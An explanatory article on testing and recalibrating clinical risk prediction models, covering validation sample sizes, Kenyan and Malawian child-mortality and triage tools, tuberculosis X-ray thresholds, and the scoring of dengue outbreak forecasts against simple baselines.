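Prospective evaluation is also rare. Ten of the 26 studies of children collected at least some of their data prospectively, meaning that researchers planned the data collection before enrolling patients. This improves the data, but it doesn't mean that the models made predictions before the outcomes occurred. Only two of the 26 models had reached real-time testing.

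Small numbers of patients explain only some of this neglect. The median study of adult deaths had 8,367 participants, enough for a precise test if researchers had kept some of the data separate or found a second hospital of similar size. Finding a second hospital is probably harder, since it must have recorded the same inputs and be willing to share them.

Delpino and colleagues also combined the AUCs of all 88 studies. The average was 0.831 in high-income countries and 0.830 in low- and middle-income ones. This comparison can't show whether a model from a rich country would work in a poor one, because nearly all of the models were tested on data from the same source as their training data. The individual AUCs ranged from 0.512 to 0.99, and almost none of that variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to how well a model would perform at any particular hospital.

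### How many deaths a test needs

External data are useful only if they contain enough events. The simplest check of calibration compares the observed number of deaths (O) with the number the model predicted, or expected (E), which is the sum of the patients' predicted probabilities. If the probabilities for 1,000 patients add up to 50 but 60 patients die, O/E is 1.2. The ideal is 1, but O depends partly on luck. Another 1,000 similar patients at the same hospital would have had a somewhat different number of deaths.

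Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use this formula for the role of luck:

SE of ln(O/E) ≈ √((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

Here n is the number of patients and p is the share who die. SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. The formula uses the natural logarithm, ln, because on that scale an O/E of 0.5 and an O/E of 2 are equally far from 1.

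The formula uses the same arithmetic as coin tosses. Among n patients, the number of deaths typically varies by √(n × p × (1 − p)). Dividing this by the expected number of deaths, n × p, gives the fractional error, which simplifies to the expression above. When a fractional error is small, it is about equal to the error in the logarithm.

Suppose 5% of patients die, and researchers want a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.25 when O/E is 1. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error must be 0.223 ÷ 1.96, or 0.1138. Rearranging the formula gives the number of patients:

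n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × SE²) = 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1138²) ≈ 1,470

About 73 of these patients will die. Even with a test of this size, if the model predicts an average risk of 5%, the true average could plausibly be from 4% to 6.25%.

If only 1% of patients die, the same precision takes about 7,640 patients but still only 76 deaths. When deaths are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many there are, and halving the standard error takes four times as many deaths. A hospital with 50,000 records but only 20 deaths therefore has a small dataset for this purpose.

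O/E can equal 1 even if a model is badly wrong, because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others. Researchers therefore also estimate the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, typically too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. In Sichuan, the average slope was 0.41 even on the randomly held-back patients.

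The table applies the methods of Riley and colleagues to a well-calibrated model with a true AUC of 0.80, in a population where 5% of patients die. Each cell shows the range in which the result of a single test would usually fall.

| Patients | Deaths | O/E | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 13 | 0.59–1.70 | 0.68–0.92 | 0.48–1.52 |
| 1,470 | 73 | 0.80–1.25 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.78–1.22 |
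| 3,200 | 160 | 0.86–1.16 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.85–1.15 |

The figures in the slope column also depend on the assumption that the model's log-odds follow bell curves of equal width among patients who die and those who survive. Riley and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unrealistic, so these figures are the least certain.

The first row is close to what many studies have. The median study of children in hospital had 1,291 patients, a fifth of which is 258. Fourteen of the 26 studies had fewer than 1,470 patients, including those used for training, and one built a model of death and progression to AIDS on 100 children with HIV. Death rates differ between these studies, so 1,470 is only a rough benchmark.

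With 13 deaths, a model whose true AUC is 0.80 could easily score 0.90 or 0.70. The typical drop in AUC in external validation is smaller than that error. Riley and colleagues cite a review in which the average AUC fell from 0.787 in development to 0.757 in external data, and they advise planning for a drop of 0.05. A test with 13 deaths could not reliably detect either drop, or even the larger one in Sichuan. With 73 deaths, a drop of 0.03 would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

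The Malawian pneumonia test had 55 admissions among 456 children. By the same formulas, its AUC of 0.87 has an interval of about 0.82 to 0.92, so the fall from 0.95 on held-back training data was probably not just chance. If O/E were 1, its interval would be about 0.78 to 1.28.

Calibration usually determines how large a validation sample must be. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 events and 100 non-events. In the simulations in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, a sample with about 100 events estimated the AUC to within about 0.05, but the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. Doubling the number of events narrowed the interval only to 0.33. For a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which happened to 1.8% of patients, Riley and colleagues calculated that estimating the slope precisely would require 9,835 patients and 177 failures.

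A small test can make a good model look bad or a bad model look good. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 external tests of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A researcher who ran only one of these tests might have rejected the model or praised it, depending on the sample.

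If a dataset already exists, researchers can use the same formulas to calculate how wide its intervals would be and decide whether a test is worthwhile before they pay for the data. Pooling records from several hospitals adds events. Predicting a more common outcome, such as hospital admission instead of death, also adds events, but the model then no longer predicts the original outcome. If none of this is possible, resampling all the patients and reporting wide intervals is better than building a model on 80% of a tiny dataset and testing it on the rest.

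### Whether one validation is enough

Researchers disagree about what can be claimed after a successful external test. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, the word "validated" has no agreed meaning, and readers may mistake it for approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that no model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so any one test shows only how a model performed in one setting at one time.

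EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. But actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. If the model had passed a test of its ranking in 2001, that result would have held for a decade, but a test of its probabilities would soon have been out of date.

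Even a model developed on a large dataset can need new validation. The covid-19 model that Riley and colleagues used in their simulation was developed on data from 66,705 patients in 260 British hospitals, and it performed well on another 8,239 patients in London. They still want it tested again because vaccines and other measures have since changed the course of the disease.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), a letter to *Nature Medicine*, argues that each hospital should test a model on its own recent patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. External validation is meant to lead to studies of whether a model helps patients, but researchers rarely do those studies, so it has become the final test. On this view, it is the wrong final test, because good results in five other hospitals don't guarantee good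 results in a sixth, and a model that fails elsewhere might still be excellent in the hospital that built it. Software that monitors and updates each hospital's copy makes recurring local validation more practical than it used to be.

*From bedside to bench* (2026) describes external validation as essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, but acknowledges that no tool is ever fully validated and that testing must be repeated. Van Calster and colleagues also want more external validation, across many places and years. They oppose only some journals' requirement that every paper on a new model include one external test, because researchers can meet it by reporting whichever hospital gave a good result.

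Testing a model in many hospitals measures how much its performance varies between places, which local testing can't do. If the model does well in 20 varied hospitals, another hospital has good reason to try it, though no guarantee that it will work there. If results vary widely, that hospital knows to be careful. External validation also saves work, because without it every clinic would have to find out for itself that a model performs poorly.

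Where a model will be used settles part of the dispute. The 2026 review of surgical models suggests matching the test to the intended use. If a model will stay in one hospital, testing it on that hospital's later patients may be enough to establish its accuracy there, but not to justify using it at the bedside. Tests in other institutions matter most for models that will be used there.

Recurring local validation is hardest where events are fewest. A district hospital that admits 100 sick children a month, of whom five die, would need about 15 months to record 73 deaths, and by then the staff, the drugs and the common infections may have changed. It would need 32 months to estimate the calibration slope with the precision in the table's last row.

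A cruder check is feasible. After six months, such a hospital should have about 30 deaths, which gives an interval for O/E of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. That is too wide to detect a model that overestimates deaths by a quarter. But if the model predicted 30 deaths and only 15 occurred, the interval would be about 0.3 to 0.8, clear evidence of a problem. The covid-19 results from 16 countries suggest that errors of this size are common when a model is used in a new setting, so the check is worth doing.

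Ten such hospitals working together would record 73 deaths in about six weeks. Their combined result would be more precise and more current than any single hospital's, but a good average could hide a hospital where the model fails. Each hospital would need to check its own, less precise result as well as the combined one, and all ten would have to record which children died, including those who died soon after going home.

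## Calibration when disease frequency changes

A model can rank patients as well in a new place as in the old one and still give badly wrong probabilities because the disease is rarer or more common there. Suppose a tool flags 90% of ill children and correctly clears 90% of the others, both in a referral hospital where one child in five has the disease and in village clinics where one in 50 does. About 69% of the children it flags in the hospital have the disease, compared with about 16% of those it flags in the clinics.

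| Out of 1,000 children | Referral hospital | Village clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Not ill but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 69% | 16% |
| Share of unflagged children who are ill | 2.7% | 0.2% |

In the village, about five in six positive results are wrong, but negative results are more reliable. The village PPV is probably an overestimate, because children often reach a village clinic earlier in an illness, with milder signs, and the tool would then detect fewer than 90% of cases.

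### What a nurse would notice

The O/E ratio is the number of observed events divided by the number expected from the predictions. If it is 0.3, only three hospital admissions occur for every ten predicted, and nurses soon learn to ignore the warnings. If it is 2, twice as many children become seriously ill as the tool predicted.

The calibration intercept measures the same error on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression, the usual method for clinical risk scores, adds up its inputs on this scale. The calibration intercept is the number to add to every patient's predicted log-odds so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high.

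The same calibration intercept can correspond to very different errors in the predicted number of cases, depending on how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81 for an ovarian cancer model tested on women, about half of whom had cancer. In that group, 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. For a rare event, the same intercept means that roughly twice as many events occur as predicted.

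With a calibration slope of 0.5 and no other error, a child with a predicted risk of 90% has an actual risk of 75%, and a child with a predicted risk of 2% has an actual risk of about 12%. The second error is worse because the nurse sends that child home. With a slope of 2, the predictions are too close to 50%, so a predicted 30% should be about 16% and a predicted 70% should be about 84%.

A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted risk. It can reveal errors that the single numbers miss, such as when a tool predicts risk accurately for very ill and very well children but not for those in between, for whom the nurse most needs help. Van Calster and colleagues consider the curve, drawn with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. They advise against relying on significance tests, because a test may not detect poor calibration in a small study and can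 give a significant result for a trivial error in a very large one.

### Smart Triage in two Kenyan hospitals

Smart Triage is a formula that sorts sick children on arrival into emergency, priority and non-urgent groups, using nine facts such as temperature, blood oxygen, pallor and whether the parent is worried. Researchers developed it at a hospital in Jinja, Uganda. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues tested it on 5,003 children at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu, in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (2024). The outcome was admission for more than 24 hours, referral to another hospital, or death soon after admission.

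The model ranked children by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.826 at Mbagathi and 0.784 at Kiambu, but its predicted probabilities were far too high. The size of the correction needed implies an average predicted risk of about 31% at Mbagathi, where 8.9% of the children had the outcome, and about 15% at Kiambu, where 4.5% did, so O/E was about 0.3 at both. Kigo and colleagues attribute the overprediction to lower admission rates and to fewer children with pallor, a common result of malaria. Malaria does not spread locally around the Kenyan hospitals.

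They corrected the formula by lowering its intercept, the constant it adds for every child. At Mbagathi they lowered it from −32.888 to −34.393, which divides every child's predicted odds by about 4.5.

| Mbagathi | Original risk | Children | Had the outcome | Recalibrated risk | Children | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 40% or more | 463 | 29% | 13% or more | 458 | 29% |
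| Priority | 8–40% | 1,027 | 7% | 2.6–13% | 750 | 9% |
| Non-urgent | 8% or less | 1,049 | 1.6% | 2.6% or less | 1,331 | 1.7% |

The observed share of children in the priority group who had the outcome was below the group's risk band before the correction and is within it afterwards.

Recalibration of this kind doesn't change how children rank by risk, because it lowers everyone's odds by the same factor. The groups changed because the researchers also chose new cut-offs. An original risk of 8% corresponds to 1.9% on the new scale, but they set the cut-off at 2.6%. That put 282 more children in the non-urgent group, six of whom had the outcome. If a hospital uses the tool only to decide whom to see first, it can keep the original formula and cut-offs, as Kigo and colleagues point out. It needs correct probabilities if a specific risk level triggers a decision, such as sending every child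 with a risk above 10% to another hospital.

Correcting the intercept worked better at Kiambu, where the calibration slope was already 1.00. At Mbagathi the slope was 0.72, and changing the intercept does not change the slope.

### Shifting, stretching and refitting

The simplest correction requires a good estimate of how common the disease is among the clinic's patients, but no local patient records. In the village example, the odds of disease fall from 0.25 to about 0.02. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old is about −2.5. Adding this to a child's predicted log-odds lowers a risk of 50% to about 7.5%, and a risk of 69% to 16%, as in the table.

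The shift is exact if ill children show the same signs in both places and healthy children do too. Real data sometimes come close to this. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested several kinds of model on patients whose event rate differed from the training data. In a stroke trial, the rate of death or dependency fell from 80% in the training data to 55% in the test patients. The formula gives a shift of −1.2, and the typical errors were between −1.1 and −1.5. In sepsis data, the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%. The formula gives +1.5, and the typical errors were between +1.2 and +1.5.

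Kigo and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which compares the local outcome rate with the model's average prediction for local patients. This formula corrects too little. Suppose the tool shows 69% for flagged children in the village and 2.7% for the rest. Because it flags fewer children there, its average prediction has already dropped from 20% to about 10%. The formula therefore gives a shift of −1.7 instead of −2.5, and the corrected risks average 3.7% when 2% of the children are ill. Fitting the intercept by regression, or repeating the correction until the average prediction matches the local rate, avoids the problem.

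When the spread of the predictions is wrong as well, researchers re-estimate the slope. This step, logistic recalibration, multiplies each patient's log-odds by one number and adds another, using a regression on local outcomes to estimate both. It leaves the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged. Refitting re-estimates the weight of every input, which can change the ranking.

The right correction depends on the type of error. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends logistic recalibration when the level or spread of the predicted risks is wrong, and a more flexible adjustment of the output when the error is curved. If patients with the same predicted risk have systematically different outcomes, only retraining or new inputs will help. In a hospital without malaria, for instance, pallor may point to a different illness with a different risk.

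Researchers have to test a recalibrated model on new patients, because recalibration automatically removes the errors it was fitted to correct in its own data. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* with RISC-Malawi, a score for the risk of death in children hospitalized with pneumonia. In Malawi, 3.2% of such children had died, compared with 8.1% of the 30,343 children admitted to 20 Kenyan hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The calibration intercept for the Kenyan children was 0.81.

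Logistic recalibration brought the intercept down to 0.04 on those same children. In the 20,326 admitted from 2019 to 2021, the intercept was 0.13 and the slope was 1.08. These later children were sicker. Severely low blood oxygen affected 24% of them, compared with 13% before, and 9.6% died. Ogero and colleagues' conclusion that the model still fell short of perfect calibration seems too harsh. An intercept of 0.81 means that the real odds of death were 2.25 times the predicted odds, and an intercept of 0.13 means that they were 14% higher. Hardly any model would have an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, especially in a test with 1,948 deaths, which can detect very small errors. The data are a bigger worry, since 68% of the records used for recalibration lacked at least one value and the researchers had to estimate what was missing.

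### How much local data each step needs

The formulas of Riley and colleagues give a rough guide to the sample size needed, because a correction can't be more precise than the test it is based on.

| Step | What it changes | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by disease frequency | Level | A trustworthy estimate of the frequency, no individual outcomes |
| Fit the intercept | Level | About 30 events if the error is twofold or more, about 75 to get within a quarter |
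| Fit the slope too | Level and spread | About 150 events |
| Refit every input | Everything, including ranking | As much as for a new model |

In Ebrahim's simulations, where the true risks were known, recalibrating on 100 local patients usually made predictions worse. With a 10% event rate, the average error of one model rose from 1.5 percentage points to 3.5, because the correction was estimated from about ten events. A flexible method that lets the calibration curve take almost any rising shape did worst, even with 500 patients. Recalibration also made predictions worse when the model had already been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population.

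When the event rate had changed, recalibrating on 500 patients cut the average error from 20–22 percentage points to about 2 in the stroke data, and from 12–14 to about 3 in the sepsis data. Recalibrating on 100 patients helped less. Recalibrating on a small sample is therefore worthwhile when the error is large, but can be worse than not recalibrating when the error is small.

Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients, but that number doesn't apply to a village clinic where illness is rare. In the real data, 500 patients included about 275 events in the stroke trial and 95 in the sepsis data. At a clinic where 2% of children are ill, 500 children would include about ten cases, and finding 95 cases would take about 4,750 children. Such a clinic will usually have to use the simple shift or pool its records with those of similar clinics.

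Refitting requires far more data. Even with 3,000 patients, the better methods in Ebrahim's simulations produced a well-calibrated model in 63–83% of samples when 10% or 30% of patients had the event, and in 35–50% of samples when 3% did. A hospital that refits on a few dozen deaths also discards what the original researchers learned from many more deaths.

### Miscalibration from balanced training data

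Balancing the training data with copied or artificial cases, so that half the rows are patients with the disease, damages calibration even if researchers avoid leakage by leaving the test data alone. If 5% of patients have the disease, balancing multiplies the odds of disease in the training data by 19, so the model gives a 50% risk to a patient whose real risk is about 5%.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing. Balancing slightly lowered the AUC, by 0.002 to 0.01 depending on the method, and raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. Balancing is usually meant to catch more of the rare cases, but lowering the model's cut-off does that without distorting the probabilities.

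Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is more favorable to SMOTE. In five public datasets, SMOTE widened the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.9 percentage points, and Liu judged the gain in ranking usually worth it. Balancing by discarding healthy patients was far worse, widening the gap from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points in a dataset with 70 non-cases per case. Liu found that one recalibration step after training corrected the miscalibration, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration could not always do so.

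The case against balancing classes is stronger for clinical models. Andersen and colleagues used more datasets, all of them medical, and found that balancing harmed calibration without improving ranking. Recalibrating the model afterwards also uses up scarce cases. The problem is easy to overlook because none of the 71 empirical studies in the SMOTE review reports any measure of calibration.

### Tuberculosis X-ray software

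Computer-aided detection software scores a chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. The score is not the probability that a person has tuberculosis, though it looks like one. In a Ugandan screening program, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) found that only 2.5% of tested people with scores of 0.4 to 0.59 had the disease (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*).

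What a score means also depends on the person. Sung and colleagues calculated the score at which the program would find one case for every 50 tests.

| Group | Score matching a 2% chance of tuberculosis |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

Among the people screened, tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women, and older people had more lung abnormalities from other causes. With separate thresholds, the program would have caught 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% using a single threshold that gave the same number of false alarms. The gain is small and barely significant, so separate thresholds are worth using only if they don't complicate the work.

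Programs often choose thresholds based on what the laboratory can handle. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile screening project in Manila whose software scores X-rays from 0 to 100. The team ran 641 earlier X-rays through the software and found that a threshold of 27 would refer 35% of people, the same share as the project's radiologists had. The project started with a threshold of 25. The laboratory could test about 30 of the 87 people screened each day, and after two weeks referrals were above that limit, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it chose 32. Referrals fell from 32.6% to 24.7% of those screened, and the share found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

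This method is practical for the many programs that can't afford the full research study that the World Health Organization's more rigorous procedure requires. But the method doesn't show how many cases the higher threshold missed, because most people who scored below it never gave sputum. Other programs use the manufacturer's setting. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that Mozambique's national program used the default of 0.5 until it could calibrate locally.

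The Ugandan figures also depend on how many untested people had tuberculosis. About 83% of those screened scored below 0.1, and the program didn't ask them for sputum. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, which gives a sensitivity of 79% at the default threshold of 0.5. If 0.3% had it, the estimated national rate, the sensitivity would be 66%.

### When deaths go unrecorded

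Recalibration assumes that the local outcomes are correct, and where many outcomes go unrecorded, it can turn a good model into a bad one. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 children home, and a model correctly predicts that 100 will die within two months. If 50 of them die at home without the hospital learning of it, the records show only 50 deaths, the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is 0.5, and the model appears to overpredict twofold.

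If the hospital recalibrates to its records, which are missing deaths, a child with a true risk of 40% will get a predicted risk of about 20%. A program that visits every child with a predicted risk above 30% will skip this child. The error is hard to detect from the AUC, because a true AUC of 0.80 will appear as 0.78 if the deaths are missing at random.

Losses of this size have occurred in HIV care. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, a 2008 study of 410 patients on combination HIV drugs, found 29 deaths in the clinic's records. When the researchers phoned or visited the patients who had stopped coming, the count rose to 69. A model that correctly predicted 69 deaths would have had an O/E of 0.42 based on the clinic's records alone. Even 69 may be too low, because the 22 patients they could not find had started treatment with much weaker immune systems than those still in care.

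Following up a sample of lost patients costs less than following up all of them. In *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, researchers in Zambia tried to trace 2,892 of 28,111 patients who had dropped out of contact, and learned what had happened to three-quarters of that sample. When they counted the deaths they found and scaled up to all the lost patients, estimated two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0%.

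The scaling has to match the way the sample was drawn. Suppose a model rates 200 of the 1,000 discharged children as high risk and 800 as low risk. Staff phone 100 families in each group and learn of 15 deaths in the high-risk group and two in the low-risk group. Scaled up separately, these represent 30 and 16 deaths, a total of 46. Pooling the 200 calls would give 85, because high-risk children make up half the sample but only a fifth of all the children. The low-risk estimate is also very uncertain, since two deaths in 100 calls are compatible with anything from about two to 56 deaths among the 800. It would be better to call more low-risk families.

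Checking patients' charts is easier than finding their families. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from a sample of charts, assuming the charts contain the true outcome. Chart review catches deaths that a clerk failed to enter in the database, but not deaths at home. Linking records between clinics has the same limit. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* found that linkage in southern Africa revealed many patients who had moved to another clinic, but no deaths outside health facilities. It also warns against applying one region's correction to another.

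A hospital network can check for missing deaths before paying to trace patients by comparing O/E across clinics. If O/E is near 1 at clinics that keep track of nearly all their patients and falls as the share of lost patients rises, missing deaths are the more likely explanation. Studies can also plan from the start to collect complete outcomes. For *Risk scores for predicting early antiretroviral therapy mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, staff in Botswana made up to five phone calls and two home visits to patients who missed an appointment, then searched the national death registry for those they could not reach.

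Unrecorded deaths can only lower the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E). When O/E is above 1, as it was for RISC-Malawi in Kenya, more deaths occurred than the model predicted. Counting any missing deaths would widen that gap, so they are no reason to avoid raising the predictions. When O/E is below 1, missing deaths may explain the shortfall, so if nobody has traced the patients lost to follow-up, a hospital should trace a sample before lowering predicted risks.

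## Testing outbreak forecasts against simple baselines

Forecasts for a place are harder to score than risk estimates for a patient, because the outcome is a count that might be 10 one month and several hundred a few months later. Researchers use several scores, and in Bangladesh the best of the same ten models differed between two of them. Most scores also mean little unless they are compared with what a simple rule would have scored on the same months.

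### Errors in cases

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the misses. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large misses extra weight.

Suppose a district has 10 dengue cases in each of four months and 160 in a fifth. One forecaster predicts 10 cases every month and another predicts 40, the monthly average.

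| Forecast for every month | Average miss | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 30 | 67 |
| 40 cases | 48 | 60 |

The forecast of 10 has the smaller average miss even though it leaves out the epidemic. In general, forecasting the median minimizes the average miss and forecasting the mean minimizes the RMSE. Dengue counts usually include many quiet months and a few huge ones, so a model tuned to reduce its average miss tends to forecast too low. The RMSE has the opposite weakness, since one epidemic can account for most of it. In the example, the fifth month accounts for 80% of the second forecaster's squared error and all of the first's.

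### Scores for a range of outcomes

Planners need to know how bad next month might be, so many models give a range or a full set of probabilities. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true count, and it should be about 80% for 80% ranges. A forecaster could reach that figure by giving uselessly wide ranges most of the time, so a useful score also has to reward narrow ranges.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for a full set of probabilities:

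CRPS = average distance from forecast to actual count − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of 100 cases and a 50% chance of 200, and 200 occur. The average distance from the forecast values to the actual count is 50. Two random draws from the forecast also differ by 50 on average, and the CRPS subtracts half of that difference, giving 50 − 25 = 25. A single prediction of 150 would score 50, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the actual count. If 150 cases had occurred, the single prediction would have scored 0 and the split forecast 25.

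The weighted interval score (WIS) is similar but needs only a few ranges. Each range's score is its width plus a penalty if the true count falls outside. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the range missed. (The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability outside the range, here 0.2.)

| Actual cases | Score of the range 100–300 | Score of the range 180–220 |
|---|---|---|
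| 200 | 200 | 40 |
| 250 | 200 | 340 |
| 350 | 700 | 1,340 |

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores for several prediction ranges, such as the 50%, 80% and 95% ranges, with the absolute error of the median forecast. It multiplies each range's score by half the probability outside that range, so the wide ranges don't dominate. With many ranges, the WIS comes close to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

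Unlike these two scores, a logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster without limit for giving zero probability to something that then happens. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* compares the forecasts of 16 teams, and some of them made this error.

As with a patient's risk, researchers evaluate outbreak probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If outbreaks occur in 6% of months, always forecasting a probability of zero gives a Brier score of 0.06. That looks excellent when the worst possible score is 1, so a Brier score also needs to be compared with a baseline's.

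### Skill and the choice of baseline

Skill is the proportion by which a model improves on a baseline's score:

skill = 1 − (model's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill of 0.2 means that the model's score is 20% lower. Skill is negative if the baseline did better.

A seasonal average predicts that this July will resemble past Julys. A persistence forecast predicts that next month will resemble this month, and can be hard to beat one month ahead in the middle of an epidemic. For forecasts further ahead, the seasonal average is usually harder to beat. Drawing a random month from the past is a much weaker baseline than either.

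Models can do surprisingly well using only the time of year. *Spatio-temporal modelling of dengue counts in the Central Valley of Costa Rica* (Chen, Chou-Chen and Liao, 2026) compared 16 models of weekly cases in four neighboring municipalities. The best model in each of two groups used smooth yearly curves instead of rainfall and temperature, though errors among the top ten models varied by only about 0.6 cases a week per municipality. The paper outlines a test on unseen weeks but reports no results from one, so the comparison doesn't establish how well the models would forecast.

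A model may also beat a baseline for a reason other than the one its developers assume. Finch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore*, found that a climate model's CRPS was 54% better than a seasonal baseline's. Adding the time since the dominant serotype last changed raised the improvement to 60%. But both models used the earlier weeks of the current year to estimate how bad that year was, which the baseline could not do. Some of the 54% probably comes from that adjustment, since the climate inputs explained none of the year-to-year variation that the model would otherwise have attributed to the year itself.

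Finch and colleagues' best model detected outbreak weeks with an AUC of 98%, but its predictions had no lead time and used information up to the week in question. A health officer in Singapore would need more warning, since local authorities take about two months to curb an outbreak, according to one estimate they cite.

The share of outbreaks a model catches should also be compared with a baseline. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* assesses forecasts issued three months before the 2014 World Cup in Brazil. The model identified 57% of the areas that turned out to have high dengue risk, compared with 33% for seasonal averages. A model that warns more often will catch more outbreaks, so the comparison should also include false alarms.

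### Why the outbreak threshold matters

Many health services want a warning more than a predicted case count, so someone has to define an outbreak. Suppose a district had 40, 50, 60, 70 and 180 dengue cases in the last five Julys, and 150 this July. Whether this July counts as an outbreak depends on which of four common rules is used.

| Rule | Threshold | Outbreak this July? |
|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 70 | Yes |
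| Mean plus one standard deviation | 137 | Yes |
| 95th percentile | 158 | No |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 194 | No |

The highest threshold depends almost entirely on the year with 180 cases. Some researchers replace past outbreak years with earlier years. If the replacement year had 55 cases, the mean plus two standard deviations would drop from 194 to 77, and this July would easily count as an outbreak.

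The threshold that defines an outbreak affects a model's scores even if its forecasts stay the same. Lowering it makes outbreaks more common, which raises the share of alarms that are correct (PPV). When the threshold is high, outbreaks are rare, and accuracy and the Brier score look better even for a model with no skill. A threshold can also turn a small error into a complete failure. If the threshold is 194 cases and 195 occur, a forecast of 190 misses the outbreak, while a forecast of 400 gets full credit.

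Researchers should choose the outbreak threshold before they see the scores and base it on how the health service would respond. A threshold that a district exceeds every other year is too low to trigger a costly emergency response.

### D-MOSS in Vietnam

Most dengue forecasts are scored only on past data, but Vietnam has had an operational system since June 2019. D-MOSS (the Dengue forecasting Model Satellite-based System) issues monthly forecasts for all 63 provinces, one to six months ahead. It combines several statistical models and uses recent dengue cases, satellite data and 42 versions of a seasonal climate forecast from Britain's Met Office. Users can see the probability that cases will exceed an outbreak threshold, which they can set using any of the four rules in the table above.

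*Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's forecasts with observed cases from July 2019 to September 2022. Most published models lack a prospective evaluation like this one. The main baseline was a seasonal average, which predicts each month's cases from the same calendar month in all earlier years since 2002. The table shows the RMSE in monthly cases per 100,000 people.

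| Lead time | D-MOSS | Seasonal average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20.35 | 23.93 | 15% |
| 2 months | 26.02 | 28.28 | 8% |
| 3 months | 27.96 | 32.55 | 14% |
| 4 months | 28.52 | 33.14 | 14% |
| 5 months | 25.37 | 34.43 | 26% |
| 6 months | 25.99 | 35.38 | 27% |
| All | 25.70 | 31.29 | 18% |

Campbell and colleagues report an overall improvement of 17.8%. D-MOSS also predicted the month of peak dengue more accurately, with an average error of 2.55 months against 4.09 for the seasonal average. It had no overall advantage in predicting the shape of the epidemic curve, which the researchers measured with dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses time to line up two curves, then adds up the remaining distance between them. The distance was 310.63 for both, though D-MOSS did better at one, five and six months ahead and worse at two to four.

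Campbell and colleagues emphasize that accuracy didn't fall steadily as forecasts reached further ahead, and that the advantage over the seasonal average was largest at five and six months. They attribute this to the seasonal climate forecasts. If they are right, a province could plan mosquito control half a year ahead. However, an earlier test on historical data found that D-MOSS was less accurate than a baseline at four to six months.

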